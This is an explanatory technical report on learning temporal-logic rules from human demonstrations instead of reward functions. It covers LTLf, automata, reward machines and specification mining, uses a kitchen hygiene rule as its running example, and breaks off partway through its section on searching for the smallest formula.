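# Learning Temporal Rules from Human Demonstrations Instead of Rewards

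## Demonstrations, rewards and temporal rules

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods in robotics and machine learning in which a person performs a task and a program infers from the record what the task was. It suits tasks that are easy for people to do but hard to specify, such as driving. Most researchers infer a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each moment of behaviour, and then train a machine to collect as much reward as it can. Fewer infer *temporal rules*, which are conditions on order and history that a whole run of the task either meets or fails. For example, a rule for a kitchen might be "after handling raw meat, do not serve food until you have washed".

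Someone who sees only the moment when a cook puts a plate on the counter cannot tell whether the cook has kept that rule, because it depends on what happened earlier. The usual kind of reward scores one moment at a time, which is the main reason some researchers looked for something else to learn.

### Traces, policies and rewards

A *trace* is the recorded sequence of states, actions or events in one run of a task. A *demonstration* is a trace that a person or other expert produced while doing the task acceptably, or nearly so. Many papers use "trace", "demonstration" and "trajectory" interchangeably, but the distinction is useful because some methods also learn from traces of failed runs.

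The standard model of the task itself is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. As Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, an MDP consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of starting in each state and of moving between states, a reward function r, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a horizon T, the number of steps, which may be infinite. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected discounted return. For a single run, the discounted return is this sum, carried on through all T steps:

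$$r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^{2}\,r(s_2,a_2)+\cdots$$

Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 to the total. The reward in this formula is a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state and action. (Gleave and Toyer also let it depend on the next state, which changes little.) A cook who earns a point per plate gets the same point with clean or dirty hands, unless the state records whether the hands are clean.

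### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for a good policy. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) as inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour or policy. This has an advantage over simply copying the behaviour, because a reward can guide a machine through situations the demonstrator never met.

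Two difficulties appear at once. Many different rewards fit the same behaviour, the extreme case being a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. And people make mistakes, so there may be no sensible reward under which the demonstrations are strictly optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both by treating the demonstrator as probabilistic. They describe each trace ζ by a list of feature counts f (for a car journey, miles of each type of road and numbers of left and right turns), give each feature a weight θ, and add up. Where actions have predictable results, the probability of a trace is then

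$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta^{\top}f_{\zeta}}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where Z(θ) is the sum of the numerator over all possible traces, so that the probabilities add up to one. Traces with equal reward are equally likely, and better traces are exponentially likelier. One extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7, and three extra units multiply it by about 20. A clumsy trace is improbable but never impossible. The learner picks the weights that make the demonstrations most probable, and at that point the model's average feature counts match those in the data. Many distributions over traces would match them. This one has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds no preference beyond what the matching requires.

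Ziebart and colleagues tried this on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles, and modeled the road network as an MDP with over 300,000 states. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route matched at least 90% of the driver's route by distance in 53% of cases, compared with 43% for predicting the fastest route and about 51% for the best rival IRL method. So the learned reward captured something about drivers, though its lead over other learned rewards was small. Route choice also suits a reward of this form, because how much a driver dislikes a left turn depends little on the turns before it.

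Gleave and Toyer explain that when actions have uncertain results, maximising the entropy of whole traces biases the model towards actions with unpredictable and possibly risky outcomes. Maximising *causal entropy* instead avoids this, because it counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices.

### Propositions and the language of rules

A temporal rule sorts whole traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) defines a *specification* as the set of acceptable traces. Even short tasks have a huge number of possible traces, so researchers describe the set with a formula instead of listing its members.

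The smallest parts of a formula are *propositions*, yes-or-no facts about a single moment. A *labelling function* maps each raw state to the propositions that hold in it. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the example of a robot driving around an office floor. Its raw trace is a curve through the building, which labelling turns into a sequence that begins {lab, charger, wifi}, {lab, wifi}, {kitchen, wifi}. These labels leave out the robot's speed, so no rule over these propositions can refer to it. Someone has to choose the labels, and that choice limits which rules a learner can find.

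In the kitchen example, suppose exactly one event happens per step. The cook handles raw meat (r), washes (w), serves food (s) or does none of these (n). The labelling function has already turned the raw record, which may be a video, into letters, so a trace is a short string such as r w s.

Rules over such strings are written in *linear temporal logic on finite traces*, or LTLf. The original linear temporal logic (LTL) describes programs that run forever, whereas demonstrations end. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) shows how the logic changes when traces are finite. A formula combines propositions with the connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and with operators that refer to later steps. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first step.

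| Formula | True at the first step if | True on | False on |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬s ("always") | no step is a serving | r w n | r w s |
| F w ("eventually") | this step or some later one is a wash | r n w | r n s |
| X w ("next") | there is a next step, and it is a wash | r w s | r n w |
| ¬s U w ("until") | a wash comes, with no serving before it | r w s | r n n |
| ¬s W w ("weak until") | no serving comes before the first wash, and a wash may never come | r n n | r s w |

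Only the operators X and U are basic. Until, φ U ψ, is true at step i if ψ is true at some step j ≥ i of the trace and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j. F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ for ¬F ¬φ. Weak until, φ W ψ, is (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ, so φ must hold either until ψ does or to the end of the trace. Some papers have no W and use release, R, instead. *DeepDFA* (2026), for instance, defines φ R ψ as ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ), so φ W ψ can be written as ψ R (φ ∨ ψ).

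Most of the surprises come at the end of the trace, where X w and X ¬w are both false because there is no next step. Many papers therefore add a "weak next", which is true at the last step whatever formula it is applied to. In *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025) write X! for the strong version and plain X for the weak one, so X w can be false at the last step in one paper and true in another. De Giacomo and Vardi exclude the empty trace, but Roy and Huang (2026) allow it in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*.

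Some familiar patterns lose their usual meaning on finite traces. Over infinite time, G F w means that washing recurs forever, and Tumova and colleagues use this pattern for a robot that must patrol a room periodically. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace it means only that the last step is a wash, which is probably not what someone writing "always eventually wash" intends. For example, the trace s r w satisfies the formula, but r w s does not.

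Experts also make mistakes when they write temporal formulas. Tumova and colleagues give their office robot a formula that is meant, among other things, to keep it off an epoxy floor. They write this part as ¬G epoxy, which only rules out standing on the epoxy at every step. The ban they describe in words is G ¬epoxy. Misplacing a symbol is easy, which is a fair argument for learning rules from behaviour. Roy and Huang start from the same problem, noting that turning intended behaviour into a formula is error-prone, especially for people without training in logic.

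### The kitchen rule and its automaton

The intended rule for the kitchen is

**G(r → (¬s W w))**

Whenever the cook handles raw meat, they may not serve from that step on until they have washed. Three short traces show how the rule works.

- **r w s** keeps the rule. Raw meat at step 1 brings the condition into force, and the wash at step 2 comes before any serving. Steps 2 and 3 contain no raw meat, so the "if" part is false there and they impose nothing new.
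- **r s w** breaks it. After the raw meat at step 1, the cook serves at step 2 with no wash in between. The wash at step 3 is too late.
- **s r n** keeps it. The serving comes before the raw meat, so nothing forbids it. After the raw meat the cook never washes, but never serves either.

The last trace, s r n, satisfies the rule only because the rule uses weak until (W). Replacing W with U would make the rule stricter, and s r n would fail because the cook handles raw meat and never washes afterward.

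Instead of the tedious work of checking a formula at every step, we can use an equivalent *deterministic finite automaton*, which reads the trace once from left to right. As defined in *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026), it has a finite set of states, including a start state, a transition function that gives the next state for each state and symbol, and a set of accepting states. It accepts a trace if it is in an accepting state when the trace ends.

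The automaton for the kitchen rule has three states: clean, contaminated and broken. It starts in clean. Raw meat takes it from clean to contaminated, and the other three events leave it in clean. A wash takes it from contaminated back to clean, a serving takes it from contaminated to broken, and more raw meat or an idle step leaves it in contaminated. No event leads out of broken. Every state except broken is accepting. The sequence r s w takes the automaton from clean to contaminated to broken, where it stays despite the final wash. The sequence r w r s takes it to broken at the fourth step, because raw meat is handled again after the wash.

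These three states hold all the history needed to check the rule. How long ago the cook touched the meat, and how many times, makes no difference. Every LTLf formula has an automaton of this kind that accepts exactly the traces on which the formula is true. The automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula, according to *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023). De Giacomo and Vardi note that some automata, such as one that accepts only traces with an even number of steps, have no equivalent LTLf formula.

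### Prohibitions and obligations

The kitchen rule is a *prohibition*, because a finite piece of behaviour can break it and nothing the cook does afterwards can repair it. F w, "wash at some point", is an *obligation* to reach something. A cook who has not washed yet may still meet it, and once the cook has washed, no later event can undo that. *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* (2023) defines the two kinds using prefixes, the beginnings of a trace. A formula's safety property holds if every non-empty prefix satisfies the formula, and its reachability property holds if some prefix does. Negating a property of one kind gives a property of the other, so "never serve" is the negation of "serve at some point".

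Computer scientists usually call the two kinds "safety" and "liveness". De Giacomo and Vardi warn that "liveness" fits finite traces badly, because a liveness property, strictly defined, is one that no finite run can settle.

A single formula can contain both. The stricter kitchen rule, which replaces W with U, has the same three states and transitions as the original, but the contaminated state no longer accepts. Serving with dirty hands still violates the rule permanently, but a run that stops before the wash now also fails, even though one more step could have satisfied the rule. Roy and Huang use a mixed rule of this kind for a delivery robot, G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)), which requires a delivery after every pickup, with no other pickup in between. A robot that stops after picking up one object can still comply by delivering it, but picking up a second object before that delivery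 violates the rule permanently.

Prohibitions can be much harder to learn than obligations. Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Mining Beyond the Bools*, using FrozenLake, a game in which a player crosses a grid to a goal square without stepping into holes. They gave their program two successful traces and two that ended in a hole. On the first attempt it returned the correct obligation, "eventually be at the goal", but its prohibition was "never move up", which fit all four traces. A controller built on these formulas moved straight down into a hole. With that failure added to the data, the program prohibited two of the three holes, and the next controller fell into the third. The program found the right prohibition only after this second failure. This is one board and a handful of traces, but the asymmetry is easy to understand, because every successful run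 ends at the goal, while a failed run reveals only the hole it ended in.

### Two lines of research that met

Work on learning temporal rules began in software engineering. Bathie and colleagues trace its forerunners to the 1970s, when Wegbreit and Caplain proposed ways to generate properties of programs automatically. Ammons, Bodík and Larus introduced the name "specification mining" in their 2002 paper, *Mining Specifications*. They were addressing a practical problem, which was that tools that search a program for errors need a description of correct behaviour, and programmers rarely write one.

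Ammons and colleagues recorded running programs and learned a description of their behaviour from the recordings. One of their examples is the protocol for network sockets, in which a program must create a socket, bind it to an address, listen, accept connections, read and write, and close what it opened. Their system collected traces of these calls and fitted an automaton to them. It then deleted the transitions that the traces rarely used, on the assumption that common behaviour is often correct. Their sample program has a bug that leaves the socket open on a rare exit, and an automaton learned from the ordinary runs can expose it. Learning from demonstration relies on a similar assumption, that people do the task properly most of the time. Early mining tools looked for a few fixed patterns. According to Bathie and colleagues, the first tool to cover every LTLf formula was Texada, in 2015.

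IRL came out of control theory and artificial intelligence. Rudolf Kalman posed an inverse problem of optimal control in 1964, and Ng and Russell (2000) stated the problem for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The paper mentions that a solution could be used to acquire a skill from an expert or to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. Neither use has much to do with debugging, and the two literatures developed largely apart for more than a decade.

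Research on IRL and research on mining temporal rules came together around 2017. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, addressed two criticisms of IRL: that people find learned rewards hard to understand and correct, and that some moral and social goals are too temporally complex for a reward function to represent. They kept IRL's setting, an agent acting in a stochastic MDP, but learned a temporal logic formula instead of a reward function. Earlier rule miners had worked with deterministic program traces. For an agent in an uncertain world, fitting the record is not enough, since "anything may happen" fits every record. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore looked for short formulas that the observed behaviour satisfies and random behaviour does not. In the same year, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues adapted the maximum-entropy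 idea to rules by asking how probable the demonstrations would be if the demonstrator were trying to satisfy a given specification. In their example, a robot that steps in water must dry off before it may recharge, which has the same structure as the kitchen rule that a cook who handles raw meat must wash before serving.

Later research has continued to draw on both fields. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) looks for the shortest formula that separates good traces from bad ones, as in specification mining, but assumes that faulty sensors may have corrupted the traces. The method groups each recorded trace with all the traces that differ from it in at most a set number of propositions. The formula must fit at least one trace in each group, with some allowance for wrongly labelled examples. In the kitchen, a camera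 that missed a wash would record r w s as r n s, and a method that took the recording as correct would have to find a rule that permits r n s.

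## What a temporal rule can express and what a reward can express

The case for learning rules instead of rewards, much of which comes from Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, has five premises.

1. Much of what people want from a task depends on what has already happened in it.
2. A Markov reward cannot state a want of that kind.
3. Separately learned rules combine safely, and separately learned rewards do not.
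4. People can read a rule and check it.
5. A rule learned in one setting still works in another.

Premises 2 and 3 come first because they can be tested with pencil and paper. The others depend on evidence about people and machines, which the report discusses later. Premise 2 is true, but a standard fix makes it matter much less. Premise 3 holds up better, though "safely" is too strong.

### The kitchen rule without memory

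Suppose a reward assigns one fixed number to each kitchen event: R(r), R(w), R(s) and R(n). Serving is correct after r w but not after r alone, yet it receives R(s) in both cases.

Discounting makes the total reward depend slightly on the order of events, but four traces show that no choice of numbers lets the reward express the rule.

| Trace | Keeps the rule? | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|
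| r r w | yes | R(r) + γR(r) + γ²R(w) |
| w s s | yes | R(w) + γR(s) + γ²R(s) |
| r s w | no | R(r) + γR(s) + γ²R(w) |
| w r s | no | R(w) + γR(r) + γ²R(s) |

The first two traces, which are acceptable, contain between them the same events at the same steps as the last two, which are not. The returns of each pair therefore add up to the same total, whatever the rewards and the discount, so acceptable traces cannot always score higher than unacceptable ones.

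Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that the problem is general. They considered three ways of stating a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of traces. For each, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one example, an agent has two actions in each of two states and must choose a different action in each state. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so choosing the same action in both states is optimal too. Another example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state records only the agent's position.

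Such cases also arise when tasks are chosen at random. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked whether some Markov reward made exactly the policies in each set optimal. In nearly every configuration they tried, some of the sets had no such reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, which matters for premise 5. They gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or reports that none exists.

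One of their counterexamples is less worrying. It requires a reward to separate two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, and it is hard to see what anyone loses when a reward cannot do that. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), which revisits the counterexamples, also points out that the limits apply to rewards that are Markov in the same state space as the task. A designer who can change the state space can therefore avoid them.

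### Adding the automaton to the state

The way out for the kitchen is to record whether the cook's hands are contaminated. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, turned this into a general method. A *reward machine* is a finite automaton that moves from state to state as events happen, and its current state determines how much reward each event earns. (In the full version each machine state selects a whole reward function. The simple version, which is enough here, outputs a number.)

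Adding rewards to the kitchen automaton turns it into a reward machine. Suppose serving has a reward of 1 in the clean state and −10 in the contaminated state, and everything else has a reward of 0. Then r w s receives 0, 0, 1, while r s w receives 0, −10, 0. Because the reward for serving depends on the machine's state, it is not Markov in the kitchen's states alone. It is Markov in pairs of kitchen and machine states, so ordinary reinforcement learning works on the pairs, though there are up to three times as many states.

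Toro Icarte and colleagues explain that a reward machine can distinguish histories that a finite set of regular expressions can tell apart, but it cannot count without limit. It therefore cannot express a rule such as "never serve more plates than you have washed" in a kitchen with no maximum number of plates. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) describes some newer, more expressive variants that add numerical reasoning or a stack. The basic version is enough for LTLf rules, because every LTLf formula has an equivalent finite automaton. If all runs have the same length, a machine can give a reward of 1 at the last step when that automaton accepts and 0 otherwise. The expected return then ranks policies by their probability of keeping the rule.

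So premise 2 is about memory. A reward can express the kitchen rule if it has the right memory, but not if it has none. An objective can be pass-or-fail or graded, with or without memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives an example of a graded objective with memory, in which a miner who reaches the market earns 1 after collecting gold, 1.1 after collecting platinum, and nothing after doing things in the wrong order.

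There is still something left of premise 2 for anyone who learns from demonstrations. A designer who already knows the rule knows which automaton to add, but a learner does not. Storing the entire history would cover every possibility, but Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that the number of states then grows exponentially. With four kitchen events, ten steps already have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible histories, where the rule's automaton needs three states. A learner that wants a reward with memory has to search for a small automaton, and by then it is doing most of the work of learning a rule. (Whether demonstrations can single out the right reward machine is a question of identifiability.)

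### Pass-or-fail against graded

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, including Markov rewards, reward machines and LTL. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, it proves whether the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can. An LTL formula ranks policies by their probability of satisfying it. LTL and reward machines can each produce rankings that the other cannot.

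LTL cannot express degrees of success. When nothing is random, each policy produces a single trace, and a formula is either true or false on it, so one formula can sort policies into at most two classes. Suppose three cooks all follow the hygiene rule and serve one, two and three plates. A reward of 1 per plate ranks all three, but a single formula can only split them into two groups, such as those who serve at least two plates and the one who does not.

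The rankings that reward machines cannot express arise because a small change in a policy can drop the probability of satisfying an LTL formula from 1 to 0, while it changes the expected discounted reward only slightly. Take a rule against serving with dirty hands, and a cook who works forever and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking it at each step. This cook will eventually break the rule, so the probability of keeping it is 0, compared with 1 for a cook who never slips. But with γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 10 for the first breach, the careless cook's expected discounted penalty is only about 0.1.

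This gap exists only over infinite time. Over a shift of 100 steps, the careless cook keeps the rule with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90, and a reward machine that gives its reward at the end of the shift ranks the two cooks exactly as the formula does. Since demonstrations are finite, the more important limitation for rules learned from them is that a rule is either kept or broken, with no degrees in between.

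Some aims cannot be expressed as either a temporal rule or a reward. Subramani and colleagues show that no expected score of traces can express a threshold, such as wanting the rule kept with probability at least 0.95 and being indifferent to any higher probability. Their comparison covers only policies that choose actions from the current state alone, and it leaves open which of the 17 formalisms a machine can optimise in practice.

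### Rules without a deadline

When a run has no fixed length, even a simple rule such as "eventually reach the goal" is awkward to turn into a reward. If the reward is 1 on arrival, discounting can favour a fast route over a more reliable one. Suppose a quick route reaches the goal in two steps with probability 0.8 and otherwise fails, while a slow route always reaches it in ten. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the quick route scores 0.8 × 0.9² ≈ 0.65 and the slow one 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. Raising γ to 0.99 makes the slow route score higher, but for any γ below 1, a long enough safe route would still score lower than the quick one. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that no robust translation into discounted rewards exists for goals of this kind, or for prohibitions.

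Averaging rewards over time works better than discounting them if the reward has memory. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) uses the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A single visit makes no difference to a long-run average, so without memory, a car that never goes scores as well as one that goes once. A reward machine solves this by tracking whether the car has visited zero times, once or more than once, and the paper proves that a suitable machine exists for every LTL objective.

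A machine must still learn how to satisfy the rule, and discounted rewards have an advantage here. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) describes an agent with two actions. One takes it to the goal with probability p, the other takes it to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. Until the agent sees one of these moves, it can only guess which action is which. If p is 0.0001, there is about a 90% chance that it has seen neither after 1,000 tries. Since p could be smaller still, no number of tries fixed in advance is enough.

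Yang and colleagues prove that an algorithm can guarantee a probably near-optimal policy after a finite number of tries only for formulas that a known number of steps always settles. Discounted rewards allow such guarantees because the distant future hardly counts. Prohibitions are no easier than goals, since "never enter the dead end" raises the same difficulty in the same environment. The kitchen rule is therefore in the hard class for a cook who works forever and in the easy class for a 20-step run. (All this concerns learning to obey a rule that somebody has supplied, which is a different problem from finding the rule in demonstrations.)

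Weaker guarantees are possible. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, gave an algorithm that works in stages. It assumes that the smallest transition probability is 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, and collects enough data at each stage for that assumption. They prove that, with probability one, there is a finite stage after which every policy the algorithm produces is optimal. But that stage depends on unknown properties of the environment, so the algorithm cannot determine when to stop.

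### Intersecting rules and adding rewards

A machine may learn two parts of a task separately and then have to do both. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues score a trace 1 if it meets a rule and 0 if it does not, so the score for "A and B" is the minimum of the scores for A and B, and the score for "A or B" is the maximum. Two rewards are usually combined by adding them.

Suppose one learner has learned the hygiene rule and another "serve at least once". In the reward version, one learner has a reward for each plate served and the other has a penalty of 2 for each plate served with dirty hands. The penalty already includes the necessary memory, so any problem comes from adding the reward and the penalty together.

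| Trace | Hygiene rule | Serve at least once | Both rules | Sum if a plate pays 1 | Sum if a plate pays 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r w s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| r s s | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 − 4 = −2 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| r n n | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rules select the trace r w s. This is also the best trace under the rewards if each plate has a reward of 1, but if the reward is 5, the best trace is the one with two dirty servings. Learning the plate reward alone gives no reason to prefer 1 to 5, because a cook who cares only about plates behaves the same way in both cases. Maximum-entropy IRL does return a definite scale, but that scale reflects how consistently the demonstrator served plates, which is a poor measure of how much plates matter compared with hygiene.

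The discount factor can also determine whether a dirty serving increases the return. Suppose serving a plate earns a reward of 1, but a dirty serving makes a guest ill 20 steps later, for a penalty of 5. Discounted to the moment of serving, that penalty is only 0.6 with γ = 0.9, less than the reward, but 4.1 with γ = 0.99.

A designer could make the hygiene penalty larger than the total reward available from plates over the whole run. This works when the run's length is known, but the designer must know how much reward the plates give and decide that hygiene comes first. Intersecting the rules doesn't require the designer to set a relative weight for hygiene and plates.

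But the intersection of two rules can be hard or impossible to satisfy. The only way to satisfy both the hygiene rule and the rule "serve immediately after handling raw meat" is never to touch raw meat. If the run starts with raw meat, every trace scores 0, and the scores don't show which failure is less bad.

Intersecting the two rules determines which runs count as successes, but it does not give the prohibition priority when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a hurried plan satisfies both rules in 60% of runs and breaks the hygiene rule in the other 40% by serving with dirty hands. A cautious plan never breaks the hygiene rule but serves a plate in only 50% of runs. A machine that maximises the probability of satisfying both rules will choose the hurried plan.

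Recent evidence suggests that combining rules is useful in practice. Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026), in *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, trained a robot policy on demonstrations of separate behaviours, such as pressing a button or opening a drawer, along with a model that predicts the result of each movement. After training, they supplied an LTL formula and used its automaton to choose among the movements the policy proposed. The robot carried out sequences absent from its training data and did substantially better than earlier temporal-logic methods. Training on every instruction separately would have been impractical, since ten possible events give 10,000 ordered instructions of length four. People wrote the formulas in these experiments, so the results don't show how errors in learned rules would affect performance.

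### Degrees, trade-offs and emergencies

Many human goals can be achieved to a greater or lesser degree. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede that "run as fast as possible" is not a pass-or-fail task, and suggest using "win the race" instead. If every step carries some risk of losing, the runner will still hurry. This works for races, but many tasks have no opponent.

Temporal logic can also grade how well a trace meets a formula. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) scores each trace by its *satisfaction margin*, which the paper calls "robustness". This number is positive if the trace meets the formula and negative if it breaks it. For the condition x < 10, the margin at one moment is 10 − x. "Eventually" takes the largest margin over time, "always" takes the smallest, and "and" takes the smaller of its two conditions' margins. If x is 11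 and then 5, "eventually x < 10" has a margin of max(−1, 5) = 5. Li and colleagues used these margins as rewards for simulated robot arms and for a real robot that learned to place toast. In simulation, the arms learned faster and reached better margins than with hand-made rewards, though comparing margins favors a method trained on them.

Margins reintroduce some of the problems with scales. A trace that clears an obstacle by 0.3 metres and meets a deadline with 4 seconds to spare has a combined margin of 0.3, the smaller of the two numbers. If the clearance is measured in centimetres, it becomes 30 and the combined margin becomes 4. Changing units never turns a pass into a fail, but it can change which part of the task is worth improving. Margins also don't distinguish near misses from complete misses when a proposition is yes-or-no. Zoellner and colleagues point out that a robot that just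 misses a light switch gets the same margin as one that moves away from it, because the light is off in both cases.

Rewards have their clearest advantage in emergencies. Most people would break a speed limit to get an injured passenger to hospital. A rule can allow for this with an exception, "never speed unless there is an emergency", but then somebody has to decide exactly what counts as an emergency. With a reward, suppose that the penalty for speeding is 50 and that speeding saves five minutes. On an ordinary trip, where the penalty for delay is 1 per minute, speeding avoids a penalty of only 5, so it is not worthwhile. If the passenger is injured and the penalty for delay rises to 20 per minute, speeding avoids a penalty of 100 and becomes worthwhile. The same speeding penalty works for both trips and every case in between, and speeding is worthwhile whenever the penalty for delay is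 above 10 per minute.

In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) start from this speeding question and learn such penalties from behaviour. Their *soft constraint* is a penalty that the demonstrator tries to avoid but will sometimes accept. They take the ordinary reward as known, subtract an unknown penalty from it, and look for the penalty that makes the demonstrations most probable under the maximum-causal-entropy model.

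Glazier and colleagues tested their method on computer-generated demonstrations in 9-by-9 grids, where a straight move subtracts 4 from the total reward and breaking a constraint subtracts 50. Crossing a forbidden square therefore makes sense only if it saves at least 13 straight moves. With 100 demonstrations, the method almost never inferred a penalty that didn't exist. They did not count the penalties it missed, because demonstrations contain little information about squares the demonstrator had no reason to approach. When they changed the layout, a learner that kept its old penalties did better than one that started from scratch.

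Because the ordinary reward is known, the learned penalty is on the same scale, which avoids the problem with adding separately learned rewards. But each penalty applies to a single move and does not depend on what came before it. To learn the penalty for serving with dirty hands, the method would first need a state that records whether the hands are dirty.

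## Specification mining: finding a formula that fits recorded traces

Specification mining searches for a temporal formula that fits recorded traces, so nobody has to define in advance a state that records, for example, whether a cook's hands are dirty. It uses no reward or MDP and assumes nothing about who produced the traces or what they wanted. The same approach applies to logs from a kitchen, a web server or a simulated robot.

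### Filling in a template

The simplest miners fix the shape of a rule in advance and fill in the blanks. Take the template "always after a, eventually b", or G(a → F b). The four kitchen events give 12 ways to fill it with two different events. Suppose a camera has recorded four runs, in all of which the cook kept the hygiene rule:

- r w s n
- n r w s n
- s r w n
- r w r w s n

The miner scores each filling against these traces. *Adversarial Specification Mining* (2021) defines a rule's *support* as the number of times the traces could have broken it but did not, and its *confidence* as the support divided by the total number of times they could have broken it. For this template, each occurrence of a counts as one such time.

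| Rule | Support | Chances | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| after raw meat, eventually wash | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| after raw meat, eventually idle | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| after a wash, eventually idle | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| after serving, eventually idle | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| after raw meat, eventually serve | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| after a wash, eventually serve | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| each of the other six | 1 | 4 or 5 | 0.25 or less |

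Three of the four formulas with perfect scores earn them only because the cook stands idle at the end of each recording. "After raw meat, eventually wash" is not the hygiene rule either, though it looks better. The trace r s w satisfies it even though the cook serves before washing, and s r n violates it even though the cook did nothing wrong.

No two-event template can express the hygiene rule, because the rule relates three events. The template "after a, no b until c", or G(a → (¬b W c)), can express it. Of its 24 fillings, six hold on all four traces:

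- after raw meat, no serving until a wash
- after raw meat, no idling until a wash
- after serving, no washing until raw meat
- after idling, no washing until raw meat
- after idling, no serving until raw meat
- after idling, no serving until a wash

The mined rules include the hygiene rule and five unwanted ones. The three about idling depend only on the idle step at the start of the second trace, so requiring a support of at least two would remove them. *Adversarial Specification Mining* requires a support of only one. But the unwanted rule "after serving, no washing until raw meat" has a support of four, and more recordings of the same routine would only increase it.

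Real miners work similarly. According to Bathie and colleagues, the early tools Perracotta and Javert looked for patterns such as (ab\*c)\*, which fits a program that repeatedly opens a file, reads from it any number of times and closes it. Texada accepts any LTL template and returns every formula of that form that is true of the trace. The list can be long, since 100 kinds of event give 970,200 ways to fill a template with three different events. *Mining Secure Behavior of Hardware Designs* (2021), which applies Texada to hardware, therefore merges rules that share an "if" part or a "then" part.

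Confidence thresholds also apply to one rule at a time. If ten rules each fail on a different 5% of the traces, all ten pass a threshold of 0.95, but only half the traces satisfy the whole set. *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications* (2023) found that, on several event logs, every miner it tested returned a set of rules whose overall confidence was below the threshold each rule had passed.

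### Searching for the smallest formula

Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, did without templates. Their learner receives accepted and rejected traces and returns a smallest formula that is true on every accepted trace and false on every rejected one. (With no rejected traces, a formula that accepts everything would do, which is a problem of its own.)

Requiring a small formula is essential because some formula always fits. Suppose the accepted traces are r w s and s r n, and the rejected trace is r s w. The first accepted trace differs from the rejected one at step 2, where it has a wash, and the second differs at step 1, where it has a serving, so (X w) ∨ s separates them. The same method works for any data without contradictions, but on hundreds of long traces it produces an enormous formula that only lists differences.

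Neider and Gavran represent a formula as a graph with one node for each distinct subformula, so that a part used twice appears once. The number of nodes, k, is the formula's size. Children always have lower numbers than their parents, and node k stands for the whole formula. The learner then describes an unknown graph of this kind with yes-or-no variables:

- **x(i, λ)** is true if node i has the label λ, which is a proposition or an operator.
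- **left(i, j)** and **right(i, j)** are true if node j is the left or right child of node i.
- **y(i, t)**, with a separate copy for each trace, is true if the subformula at node i holds at step t.

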